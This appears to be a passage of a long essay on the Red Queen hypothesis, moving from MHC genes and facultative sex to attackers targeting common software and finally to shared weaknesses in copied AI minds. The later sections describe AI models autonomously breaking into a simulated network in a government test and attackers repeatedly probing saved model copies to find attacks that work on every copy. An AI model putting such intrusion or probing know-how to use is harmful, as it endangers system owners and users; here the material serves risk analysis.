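Some MHC lineages have lasted far longer than expected by chance. Without selection, two copies of a gene in a population of *N* individuals have a common ancestor 2*N* generations ago on average. With 10,000 individuals and 25 years per generation, that is 500,000 years. *Robust and accurate Bayesian inference of genome-wide genealogies for hundreds of genomes* (2025) reconstructed the ancestry of human DNA and found average times to a common ancestor above 10 million years in parts of the HLA region and nowhere else on chromosome 6. Humans and chimpanzees separated 5 to 12 million years ago.

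A person's HLA allele can therefore be more closely related to a chimpanzee's than to another person's. *Ancient trans-species polymorphism at the Major Histocompatibility Complex in primates* (Fortier and Pritchard, 2025) describes this sharing of allele lineages between species as rare in the rest of the genome. The sharing is strong evidence that selection has preserved variety, because an arms race in which better alleles kept replacing worse ones would have eliminated the old lineages.

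The long survival of MHC alleles is weaker evidence for Red Queen cycles. Heterozygote advantage can also maintain alleles for millions of years, without the wide swings in frequency that put rare alleles at risk of extinction. If the MHC does cycle, the swings must be mild enough, or the alleles numerous enough, for several lineages to survive every low point. In some animals, crosses between species may also have transferred alleles more recently.

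Lighten, Papadopulos and colleagues found in *Evolutionary genetics of immunological supertypes reveals two faces of the Red Queen* that arms races and preservation can both act on the MHC at once. For example, new alleles could replace old ones within a supertype while the supertype itself persists.

### Mate choice and populations with few alleles

Besides parasites, mate choice may also contribute to MHC diversity. If animals prefer mates whose MHC alleles differ from their own, carriers of a rare allele will appeal to most of the population. The allele then spreads because its carriers mate more often, even if they are no healthier. As the allele becomes common, its carriers differ from fewer potential mates and the advantage shrinks, much as it would if parasites were adapting to the allele.

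The two causes may be connected. Phillips and colleagues suggest that parasites should favour individuals that prefer mates with alleles new to the population, because their offspring would inherit the protection those alleles give. A preference for any mate unlike oneself would bring less benefit. Mate choice cannot explain the results in the infected mice and guppies, but it could account for some of the diversity in wild populations. It could not explain why sex exists, because it operates only in species that already mate.

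Some populations survive with relatively few MHC alleles. *Moderate Genetic Diversity of MHC Genes in an Isolated Small Population* (2024) reports only 11 different sequences across five genes in 48 black-and-white snub-nosed monkeys. *Adaptive Genetic Variation in Black-and-White Snub-Nosed Monkeys (Rhinopithecus bieti)* (2026) also describes the species' MHC diversity as low, but the monkeys' alleles are intermixed with those of other primates in the family tree, a sign that selection once preserved them.

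Such populations show that high MHC diversity is not essential for short-term survival. Low diversity could still be harmful, because researchers cannot sample populations that disease has already destroyed. The surviving populations may also have met few new parasites, or have variety in other immune genes.

### From diverse immune genes to sex

Even if parasites maintained every HLA allele, they might not be the reason people reproduce sexually. A population of clones can also be diverse, as the snails of Lake Poerua are, and selection against common types could help preserve that diversity. To maintain sex, parasites must make sexual parents leave more descendants than clones do.

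Heterozygote advantage would favour a heterozygous clone, which passes both alleles to every daughter. The more heterozygote advantage explains the MHC's diversity, the less that diversity supports the Red Queen hypothesis.

An advantage to rare alleles could favour sex, because sexual reproduction creates new combinations of alleles. HLA genes are close together on one chromosome, so a parent usually passes them on as a block. If two parents have four different blocks between them, their children can have four different pairs of blocks, each different from both parents' pairs. But this variety requires very little recombination within the MHC, so the MHC does little to explain why recombination is common elsewhere in the genome.

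The protection in the guppies also looks small beside the twofold cost of sex. Suppose that infection costs a clone a fraction *x* of its reproduction, and that every sexual offspring has 35 percent fewer worms and so loses only 0.65*x*. The sexuals gain ground if

1 − 0.65*x* > 2(1 − *x*),

which requires *x* to exceed 0.74. The worms would have to destroy about three quarters of the clone's reproduction. Even this is generous to sex, since an outcrossed offspring inherits half its alleles from its mother. It is therefore more like the guppies with one novel and one local allele, which had no significant protection. Guppies with both novel and local supertypes had fewer worms than guppies with only local ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the experiment, MHC type made no detectable difference to survival, although wild fish face predators and floods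 that could make a worm more costly.

Several parasites acting on many immune genes could produce a larger benefit, but to explain why sex is widespread, they would have to do so in most sexual species. Only jawed vertebrates have an MHC, and snails, nematodes and dandelions reproduce sexually without one.

Vertebrates with both sexual and clonal members, such as gibel carp, allow a more direct test. If parasites maintain sex in these carp through the MHC, clonal fish with a particular MHC genotype should leave fewer surviving daughters as that genotype becomes common, and the sexual fish should then increase. Counting parasites on fish caught at one time cannot show whether either of these changes happens.

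## Organisms that turn to sex when stressed or infected

Many organisms can reproduce either sexually or asexually, which biologists call facultative sex. For most of the year, *Daphnia* females produce daughters genetically identical to themselves. When the water becomes crowded or winter approaches, some also produce sons, and females then mate and make eggs that lie dormant in the mud. Aphids reproduce asexually for many generations in spring and summer, then usually have one sexual generation in autumn. Baker's yeast reproduces asexually while it has enough food and sexually when it starves.

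If varied offspring are a defence against parasites, an infected mother should benefit more than a healthy one from producing them. A female that can reproduce both sexually and asexually could switch to sex. One that is already sexual could mate with more males, or have more offspring with recombined chromosomes. Researchers have reported each of these responses, but parasites can trigger sex for reasons that have little to do with the Red Queen hypothesis.

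### Genes that leave a failing genotype

In condition-dependent sex, individuals in poor condition reproduce sexually more often than those in good condition. In *Condition-Dependent Sex and the Rate of Adaptation*, Hadany and Otto (2009) summarize their 2007 model, in which alleles for this behaviour spread even when sex greatly reduced fitness.

A modifier allele stays with the same genotype as long as its carrier reproduces asexually. Moving cannot benefit an allele that is already in the best genotype, but one in a poor genotype will disappear along with its carriers unless sex moves it to another. An allele that triggers sex only when its carrier is in poor condition therefore stays in good genotypes and leaves bad ones, which is why biologists call this the abandon-ship mechanism.

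Suppose that a yeast cell with a harmful allele of one gene mates with a cell that has a harmful allele of another, and that each harmful allele lowers reproduction by 20 percent. If the genes recombine freely, a quarter of the offspring are healthy, with neither harmful allele. Suppose also that sex halves the number of offspring. An allele that triggers sex then leaves half as many copies at first as an allele for staying asexual, and only a quarter of those copies are in healthy cells. But the asexual allele's copies are all in cells with a harmful allele, so they decline by 20 percent per generation relative to copies in healthy cells. After eight generations the two alleles are about equally common, and after 20 the allele that triggers sex has 11 times as many copies.

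The cell does not have to detect which of its genes is at fault. A general signal of stress or starvation is enough. Nor does the allele spread because it benefits the species, although Hadany and Otto found that it can help a population adapt. If individuals in poor condition have most of the sex, they also pay most of its cost, which removes harmful alleles faster. In their simplest model, the ratio of good to bad alleles grows each generation by a factor of

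(1 − *cσ*₁) / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *cσ*₂)],

where *s* is the harm done by the bad allele, *c* is the cost of sex, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the rates of sex in good and bad genotypes. With *s* at 0.1, *c* at 0.5 and rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the factor is 1.92, compared with 1.11 if sex costs nothing. The effect on any one gene would be much smaller in real organisms, whose condition depends on many genes.

Even without parasites, hunger or drought would make these organisms turn to sex, so an increase in sex during an epidemic is not in itself evidence for the Red Queen hypothesis.

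### Epidemics in Indiana lakes

In *Allocation, not male resistance, increases male frequency during epidemics*, Hite, Penczykowski and colleagues (2017) studied *Daphnia dentifera* and a parasitic fungus that kills it. The Red Queen should not apply to this pair because, according to the researchers, it lacks the close genetic matching that Red Queen dynamics require.

Across 32 lakes sampled between 2009 and 2015, males were more common where epidemics were larger, with a correlation of 0.43. Researchers then set up enclosures six metres deep in a lake and added the fungus to some of them. Males reached a higher share of the population in the enclosures with the fungus. The fungus had lowered the number of hosts there, so crowding was not the cause. In the laboratory, infected females had fewer offspring than healthy ones, but a larger proportion were sons. Males were about as easy to infect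 as adult females, so better resistance to the fungus did not explain their higher share.

The correlation is about as strong as those between males and infection in the New Zealand lakes. In a facultative species, then, stressed females can create such a correlation by producing more sons. This cannot explain the snail surveys, because a snail cannot switch between sexual and asexual reproduction. The enclosure experiment also ended before any females carried sexual eggs, so it shows an increase in males but not in completed sexual reproduction.

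Infection may be a more useful trigger for sex where parasites do match host genotypes, because it shows that parasites able to infect the mother's genotype are nearby. Mostowy and Engelstädter modelled host-parasite coevolution in 2012 and found that, under most of the conditions they examined, hosts whose tendency to have sex depended on infection did better than hosts with the same tendency whether infected or not.

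### Sexual and asexual offspring of the same mother

Such a trigger can be beneficial through the Red Queen only if sexual offspring resist the mother's parasites better than asexual ones do. Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, tested this with *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria*, which do have close genetic matching. In June 2013 they collected healthy females with sexual eggs from a pond in the Scottish Borders. After releasing these eggs, the mothers resumed producing genetically identical daughters, so the researchers were able to breed asexual and sexual lines from the same mother in 21 families. They exposed both kinds to *Pasteuria* collected from the pond that month and to *Pasteuria* collected a year later.

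The 2013 parasites infected sexual and asexual offspring about equally, with no significant difference. The 2014 parasites, which had been evolving alongside the mothers' generation, infected 46 percent of the asexual offspring and only 15 percent of the sexual offspring. The most resistant asexual lines were also completely different for the two sets of parasites, so the parasite population had evolved within a year.

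The 2014 parasites infected no more of the asexual offspring than the 2013 parasites did, although they should have infected more if they had adapted to the mothers' genotypes. But they produced 48 percent more spores in the asexual offspring that they infected, which is better evidence of adaptation.

Auld and colleagues consider the benefit of sex large and fast enough for selection to favour it. *Pasteuria* sterilizes its hosts, so 85 percent of the sexual offspring would stay fertile, compared with 54 percent of the asexual ones. This 1.6-fold advantage would not offset a full twofold cost of sex. The comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the two kinds of offspring seldom compete in the pond, where normally only sexual eggs survive the winter.

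Similar tests in plants have given conflicting results. Auld and colleagues describe a grass whose sexual offspring did better than asexual ones when planted near the mother, apparently because they were less susceptible to a virus. In wild garlic, sexual offspring did worse, and selection favoured common genotypes.

### Fighting parasites or waiting them out

Sex gives a *Daphnia* genetically varied offspring, but it also produces dormant eggs, which can stay in the mud until an epidemic or a hard winter is over. Duncan, Hall and Little (2009), in *Parasitism and environmental sex determination in Daphnia*, point out that sex might therefore be a way to hide from parasites. The dormant eggs would be just as safe from the epidemic if they were genetically identical to their mother.

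Duncan and colleagues raised seven clones of *Daphnia magna* in four kinds of water: plain water, water with *Pasteuria* spores, water from a crowd of healthy *Daphnia*, and water from a crowd of infected *Daphnia*. Water from crowds increased the production of dormant eggs, and more so if the crowd was healthy. Spores had no effect. Two clones produced a higher proportion of sons in water from infected crowds, and one did so in water from healthy crowds.

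Crowding was a more reliable trigger than parasites. In the pond these clones came from, sex peaks just before the yearly epidemic, but the population is also dense then. The experiment could not test whether infection itself can trigger sex in this species, because the dose of spores was too low to infect the animals.

Species whose sexual offspring are no hardier than their asexual ones provide a clearer test. Hadany and Otto mention *Strongyloides ratti*, a parasitic nematode that turns to sex in response to its host's immune defences. Sex does not give it a more resistant life stage, so dormancy cannot explain the response. *When growth becomes risky* reports that fungicide can increase outcrossing in the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*, and that some of the recombinant offspring tolerate the stress better. According to the same review, mating among starving yeast cells does not by itself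 confirm the abandon-ship theory. Researchers would also have to measure the fitness of different genotypes and how well their offspring do under the stress that triggered sex.

### More partners

New Zealand snails that are already sexual seem to mate more when they encounter parasites. In *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail*, Soper, King and colleagues (2014) put 17 males and 17 females in each of 24 containers and marked each snail with its own colour of nail polish. They added duck droppings to all the containers. Some droppings contained live worm eggs, some only bacteria and some neither. Three times a day for ten days, they recorded which snails were mating.

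Snails exposed to worm eggs formed more mating pairs, and the females had more partners. Exposure to bacteria alone made no difference. The worms take about three months to develop in a snail, so the snails were responding to exposure rather than to an established infection.

Soper and colleagues suggest that extra partners make a female's offspring more varied and so more likely to escape infection. But snails that mate more often will have more partners even if they do not seek variety. If a snail mates at random with 17 possible partners, it will have an average of 2.8 partners in three matings and 4.4 in five. Since the worm sterilizes its host, a snail at risk may also gain simply by reproducing while it still can. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether offspring with several fathers resist the worms better than offspring with one.

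### More recombinant offspring

Fruit flies always reproduce sexually, but infection changes which chromosomes they pass on. In *Fruit flies diversify their offspring in response to parasite infection*, Singh and colleagues (2015) used females with two recessive mutations, one affecting body colour and one affecting the eyes, on one copy of a chromosome and the normal alleles on the other. When such a female mates with a male that has only the mutant alleles, any offspring with just one of the two mutant traits must have inherited a recombined chromosome. About 20 percent of offspring usually do, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Why sex?* (2015).

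Singh and Schlenke report in *Fruit flies diversify their offspring when sick* that female fruit flies infected with *Serratia marcescens*, the bacterium from the nematode experiments, had more recombinant offspring. The evidence for this was modest (*p* = 0.03), since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in 100. The evidence was much stronger for females that had survived attack by parasitic wasps as larvae (*p* = 0.0002). Neither a sterile wound nor heat-killed bacteria had this effect.

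Surprisingly, the increase seemed to occur because recombined chromosomes became more likely to end up in the egg, not because the females recombined their chromosomes more. Recombination normally happens four or five days before a female lays an egg, and the timing of the increase suggested that it arose at a later stage. Nobody knows how recombined chromosomes would become more likely to enter the egg.

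The researchers measured only one stretch of one chromosome. They also did not test whether the extra recombinants resist infection better, a gap that Todd Schlenke, one of the team, acknowledged to National Geographic. Results from other species are mixed. *The effect of parasite infection on the recombination rate of the mosquito* reports that a single-celled parasite increased recombination in *Aedes aegypti*, but notes that bacterial infection does not appear to do so in house mice.

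The abandon-ship theory does not explain the flies and mosquitoes well. They have two copies of each chromosome, and recombination moves a modifier allele from one copy to the other. Poor health can come from bad genes on either copy, so the allele is as likely to move to the worse copy as away from it. Hadany and Otto say that recombination triggered by poor condition therefore evolves much less readily in such species than sex triggered by poor condition.

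### Why not have sex only occasionally?

Facultative sex makes the original puzzle harder. If a clone can outcompete a sexual population, a lineage that has sex only now and then should do so even more easily, because it gets some of the benefits of sex while losing little growth. If sex halves a lineage's growth in each generation in which it happens, a lineage that has sex once in 20 generations loses only about 3.4 percent per generation on average. Over those 20 generations, it leaves about 520,000 times as many descendants as a lineage that has sex every generation, if their offspring survive equally well. To keep up, the fully sexual lineage would need a 1.93-fold advantage in every generation, nearly the whole twofold cost, and that advantage would have to come from the additional sex.

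Parasites might give organisms that always reproduce sexually an advantage over those that do so occasionally, if the parasites adapt within a few generations. A lineage that clones itself for 20 generations would then be an easy target for most of that time. But *Daphnia magna* survives with only occasional sex, even though the parasite *Pasteuria* sterilizes it and evolves within a year. Hadany and Otto concede that their theory makes constant sex harder to explain, since none of the advantages they describe apply when every individual reproduces sexually.

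Hadany and Beker (2007), in *Sexual selection and the evolution of obligatory sex*, proposed that mate choice could lead from facultative to obligatory sex. In the abandon-ship model, the fittest individuals avoid sex because they have nothing to gain from it. If mates prefer them, however, they may leave more offspring through sex than by cloning themselves. Zimmer (2009) explains that a female can also benefit by having attractive sons. In Hadany and Beker's model, populations with this kind of mate choice could evolve to reproduce only sexually, and individuals that reproduce both ways could not take over again.

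Facultative individuals can still benefit from obligately sexual ones. In the simulations in *The evolution of obligate sex*, an allele for always having sex sometimes disappeared from a mixed population even though a population consisting only of its carriers would have been fitter. Facultative individuals occasionally mated with the carriers and so acquired their good genes without all the disadvantages of constant sex. This explanation therefore requires strong mate choice in a very wide range of species.

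Another possibility is that species that depend on sex cannot easily return to asexual reproduction. *Why Evolution Is True* mentions this kind of inertia but objects that many sexual species have evolved some asexual reproduction. That objection is strongest against the idea that sexual species can never produce clones. Facultative sex may be harder to evolve than giving up sex altogether, because a lineage has to keep both ways of reproducing working and switch between them at the right time. This could partly explain why condition-dependent sex is not more common even though theory widely predicts that it should be an advantage, a question raised in the review *Condition-dependent sex* (2016).

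## Why attackers target the most widely used software

A parasite that can infect the most common hosts leaves the most descendants, and people who attack computers have a similar reason to prefer common software. To break into a system, they need an exploit, a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in it. Developing an exploit takes skill and time, but reusing it takes almost no effort, so attackers gain more from an exploit for a popular program than from an equally good one for a rare program. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, criminals could buy ready-made malware (harmful software) for Windows on the black market for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while anyone who wanted to attack Apple's Macs had to build the tools.

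### The share at which a platform is worth attacking

Suppose that *N* people use computers and a share *s* of them use a particular platform, such as an operating system. An exploit works on a fraction *p* of those machines, each victim is worth *v* to the attacker, and the exploit costs *C* to develop. The attacker's return is

*Nspv* − *C*,

which is positive only if

*s* > *C* / (*Npv*).

Suppose there are a billion users, an exploit works on one machine in 1,000, each victim is worth $1 to the attacker, and the exploit costs $100,000. The attacker breaks even on a platform with a 10 percent market share. A platform with a 5 percent share would bring in only $50,000, so its users are safe from this attacker even if their software is no more secure than anyone else's.

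An attacker with time for only one exploit will choose the platform with the larger return, even if both would pay. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that choice would favour Macs. As MacSurfer retells the model, Windows users run antivirus software that stops 80 percent of new malware, Mac users run none, and all victims are worth the same. If *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs, the two targets pay equally well when

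(1 − 0.8)*fv* = (1 − *f*)*v*.

The value *v* cancels out, and *f* is 1/1.2, or 83.3 percent. Macs therefore become the better target once their share passes 16.7 percent, when Windows machines still outnumber them five to one. If the defences on the common platform stop a fraction *d* of attacks, the threshold share for the rare platform is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

| Attacks stopped on the common platform | Share at which the undefended rare platform becomes the better target |
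|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

Mass attacks on Macs, including one by the Flashback program, came about four years after the paper, when Macs had only 11 percent of the market. Sparrowvsrevolution reports in *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* that O'Donnell responded that he might have underestimated Windows antivirus software. For the threshold to be 11 percent, the software would have to stop about 88 percent of attacks, which is plausible. But any threshold up to 50 percent fits some value of *d*, the share of attacks stopped, so testing his explanation requires a separate measurement of how well the software worked.

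Macs may also have been safe because of their design. In 2004 MIT Technology Review attributed their safety partly to a more secure design, based on components from the Unix operating system, and partly to a user base too small to interest hackers. Snail researchers had the same difficulty telling whether a clone was heavily infected because it was common or because it was weak. Later evidence on Macs favours the explanation based on user numbers. Macs kept their Unix foundation, yet the antivirus firm Kaspersky recorded a rise in Apple malware from almost none in 2003 to around 250 instances at the time of the Flashback attacks. By then, a security specialist interviewed by Scientific American saw little difference in security between Macs and recent versions of Windows.

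### Why attackers keep using old exploits

If exploits are expensive to develop, attackers should use a few flaws for as long as they are profitable, though companies often plan their security as if attackers might use every flaw. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, tested this prediction with the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. For each version of a program, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks. Attackers typically used an exploit for two years before replacing it. The arrival of new exploits depended on how quickly users updated the software, not on how long a flaw had been known.

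Because a new exploit costs money to develop, attackers have reason to wait until updates have made the old one less effective. Suppose a program has 10 million users, each victim is worth $1 and a new exploit costs $200,000. If the old exploit still works on 5 percent of machines and a new one would work on 6 percent, replacing it brings in only $100,000 more, so the attacker waits. Once updates have cut the old exploit's success rate to 3 percent, the new one brings in an extra $300,000 and is worth developing. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) developed a fuller version of this reasoning in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, in which large initial costs make attackers delay new exploits, and compared it with two million attack signatures.

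Attackers therefore lag behind changes in software, much as parasites lag behind changes in their hosts. But attackers lag partly by choice, and their lag should shrink if exploits become cheaper.

### The monoculture warning

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop variety. In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop computers. They warned that software monocultures endanger the whole network, because machines running the same software share its flaws. According to the digital rights group EDRi, they considered the reasons for avoiding monoculture as obvious in operating systems as in farming, and wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. One of their suggestions, according to LWN's *Monopolies and security*, was to make Microsoft offer Office for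 Linux, a rival operating system.

Dan Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake over the report, which the company said he had released without its approval. About two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer wrote that the group had invented nothing and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for computers.

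The warning contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that common software attracts more attacks. The second is that identical machines fail together, even if attackers choose their targets at random. Mixing crops protects a field against the same kind of joint failure.

Using several platforms makes it less likely that all of them fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. Suppose that each platform has a 10 percent chance per year of a disastrous flaw. If everyone uses one platform, there is a 10 percent chance that everything fails. If users are split equally among four platforms with independent flaws, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 34 percent. The expected number of failed machines is the same in both cases. Four platforms are much better for a society that must keep some hospitals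 and banks running, but worse for a company whose secrets an attacker can reach through any of its machines.

Critics of the monoculture argument add that an organization can configure and update identical machines more reliably, and that badly configured machines are among the easiest to attack. This is a strong objection to mixing platforms within one office, but a weaker one to diversity between organizations, since each could still standardize on a single platform.

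### How far the parallel with parasites goes

Parasites adapt to a host genotype only after infecting it has given them an advantage, but an attacker who expects a software platform to grow can start working on an exploit before the platform is common. A platform might therefore lose the protection of being rare while it is still rare.

Attackers also care about the value of the victim, which varies far more between computers than between hosts of one species. Using rare software therefore protects ordinary users from mass attacks, but it doesn't protect valuable organizations that attackers have singled out. For example, a payment system that only one bank uses has almost no market share, but if an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing $20 million from it, the expected return is $1 million, and any exploit that costs less is worth developing.

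Common software often gets more defence as well. Exploiting or repairing a flaw takes about as much work however many people use the program, so a company with many customers can pay for more repairs. Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*, reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. These numbers may partly reflect how many flaws the products had, but they show more effort than a small developer could match. In O'Donnell's model, the rare platform becomes attractive to attackers because the common one is better defended.

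A rare platform may also share components with common ones, just as a rare clone may share resistance alleles with its neighbours. An exploit for a widely used component can then work on the rare platform too.

Software differs most from biological hosts in what happens after an attack. Parasites make common hosts rarer, which completes the cycle. Attacks on Windows have had no such effect on its share, which was still about 91 percent of PCs in 2016. People choose a platform partly because others use it, and this can outweigh the risk of using a popular target. Software therefore closely matches the first half of negative frequency-dependent selection, in which the most common type is attacked most, but not the second half, in which that type declines. There is little reason to expect Red Queen cycles among operating systems.

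### Making every copy different

Popular software does not have to be identical on every machine. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, took diversity in living things as their model and proposed randomizing details of a program that do not affect its intended function. Users would see the same program, but its internal arrangement would differ between their machines. Later techniques rearrange a program's memory or randomize its set of basic instructions.

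In the formula, randomization lowers *p*. If each machine has one of 256 equally likely arrangements and an exploit works on only one of them, it succeeds on 1/256 as many machines. The threshold share in the first example then rises from 10 percent to far above 100 percent, so the attack would not pay even if everyone used the platform.

Randomization is a reasonable analogue of recombination. It avoids the reproductive disadvantage of producing males, and a computer can reshuffle much more often than an animal can breed. But it does not remove the flaw, and it helps only against exploits that depend on the randomized details. A mistake in the program's rules, such as one that lets any user read another's files, is the same in every copy. *N-Variant Systems* points out that these techniques also depend on keeping the arrangement secret. An attacker who learns it can attack the program as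 if it had not been randomized.

Randomization also has practical drawbacks. In IT World Canada's *Security researcher says it*, Forrest explained that a program's look and function must stay constant so that users don't have to learn a new interface. Her team gave each running process its own instruction set. Engineers at Intel were unenthusiastic because they imagined having to build a different chip for each set, and the team ran its system on top of other software instead. Developers may also find it harder to trace a fault that appears in only some arrangements.

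Despite these costs, Microsoft announced in March 2006 that its next version of Windows, Vista, would scramble the arrangement of its code. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication". The change supported his view that uniformity was dangerous, but it also weakened the case for breaking up the monopoly, because one company could now supply some of the variety.

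### When exploits become cheap

All of these calculations depend on exploits being expensive. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). This is more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

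Attackers had used only 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4 percent, a share that KIberblick describes as stable. Because the total had doubled, a stable share means that about twice as many flaws were exploited. This agrees with Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

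Tests of AI systems suggest how cheap an intrusion could become. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

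The test made the task easier in some ways. The institute, a British government body, had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The computing bill also leaves out the risk of arrest and the work of choosing victims and turning access into money.

Even so, the effect on rare software could be large. If the cost in the first example fell from $100,000 to $1,000, the threshold share would fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, or a million users. At $50, it would be 50,000 users. An AI system that can work out a new attack for each network does not need to reuse an exploit, so it no longer matters how many other people use the same software. The attack is profitable whenever the expected gain from that one victim exceeds the cost of the run.

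Being rare would then give a program no protection, and could become a disadvantage, because defenders still have to find and repair flaws and a program with few users has fewer people to pay for this. AI makes that work cheaper too, but someone still has to check the reports and release the repairs. Even popular projects struggle to keep up. In October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products, began handling reports of minor flaws in public because so many were arriving. They hoped that more people would help.

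If exploits became cheap enough, rare software would lose the protection of its rarity. The situation would resemble gene-for-gene infection in which a parasite can infect every host genotype without losing fitness. A single exploit still wouldn't work on every platform, but an attacker who could afford a separate one for each would have much the same reach as that parasite.

The search for flaws shows signs of this change. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that many open-source projects are only now receiving sustained scrutiny, though it attributes part of the rise in recorded flaws to cleared backlogs. The evidence on attackers is less clear. In July 2026 attackers were using about 1 percent of the flaws that AI had discovered. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping research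 more than exploitation.

The overall share of exploited flaws cannot show whether rare programs are losing the protection of being rare, because it could stay at 1.4 percent while attackers moved from common programs to rare ones. Researchers would need to sort the exploited flaws by how many people use the affected software. If easily produced exploits are taking away that protection, flaws in programs with few users should make up a growing share of the list, even after allowing for the larger number of flaws that researchers now find in those programs.

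## What adaptive attackers imply for populations of copied minds

A copied mind is an AI system, or in theory a simulated human brain, that runs as many separate instances of one original. Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that every instance uses. One instance may be helping a student while another handles a customer's refund, but they differ only in the instructions, documents and conversations they have received. Someone could copy a brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, in the same way, but nobody has built one yet. Calling these systems minds does not imply that they are conscious.

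Copies of a mind are at least as alike as the members of a clone, since copying a file normally adds no mutations. If attackers adapt to common minds as parasites adapt to common hosts, a society that relied on one copied mind would be vulnerable in the same way as a lake's snail population made up of a single clone.

### Earlier discussions of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, treated the sameness of copies as a strength. An owner could put copies of one emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, choose a version with clear loyalties, and copy it billions of times. To keep the copies' values from drifting, the owner would let each one work for a short time, then replace it with a fresh copy of the saved original. Shulman worried about piracy, but did not consider that an attacker could use the same tests to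 look for weaknesses.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies would adapt to different tasks and might be hard to merge again, so relying on a single version could greatly reduce innovation. He still expected all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, most of an emulation's companions would be nearly identical members of its own clan or copies from other established clans.

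Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, linked the danger of brain emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing power, and destabilizing if that power was easy to steal. Eckersley later raised the possibility that an initial variety of emulations would be replaced by whichever type copied itself most (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, 2015).

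Bostrom and Shulman (2023) address shared weaknesses most directly. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they write that exact copies would let attackers experiment to find psychological vulnerabilities and perfect attacks that work on an entire "copy clan". They add that cyberattacks might favour one-to-many assaults, with much of the expected damage coming from rare, very large events. They offer these claims tentatively and without detailed argument.

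A full argument needs four premises: attackers adapt to the most common mind, an attack that works on one copy works on the rest, the population changes no faster than its attackers do, and other minds have different weaknesses.

### Searching for a weakness in private

Attackers have the same reason to study a widely used mind as they do to study a widely used operating system, and having a copy makes the search easier. A parasite tests its genotype by trying to infect a host, and may die if it fails. Someone with a copy of a mind can try one approach, restore the saved state and try another, while the other copies learn nothing about the attempts. If one approach in 10,000 works, an attacker who tries 50,000 has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

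This assumes that the attacker can get a copy. Anyone can download a model if its developer has published the weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can limit how often a user can query the model and watch for suspicious patterns.

Attackers also have reasons other than prevalence to target a mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who kills a human population destroys the country's production, whereas one who replaces a digital population can take over its production. Attackers may therefore choose targets by what they could gain control of, regardless of how many copies exist.

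### Copies that grow apart

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of "monoculture collapse," in which AI agents built on the same language model can fail on the same inputs. Extra agents therefore provide less backup than their number suggests.

Instances of one model can have different memories and instructions, so an attack that deceives one may fail on another that has seen a warning. But an attack that fails on 70 percent of a million copies still compromises 300,000. Each new instance also starts as a copy of the original, with the same weaknesses.

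*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates what such partial overlap might cost. In its model, a single agent needs $2,245 in capital to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99 percent level of safety. Each agent in a fleet of 256 needs $153 if the agents fail independently and $782 if they share a base model. Sharing a model raises the capital the fleet needs about fivefold, though each agent still needs only about a third as much as an agent on its own. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from losses by real agents.

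Emulations with years of separate experience might diverge much further, but their owners could have reasons to prevent that. Shulman's regular resets would stop copies from becoming disloyal, but they would also erase anything the copies had learned from being attacked, unless the owner added it to the saved original.

### One repair for every copy

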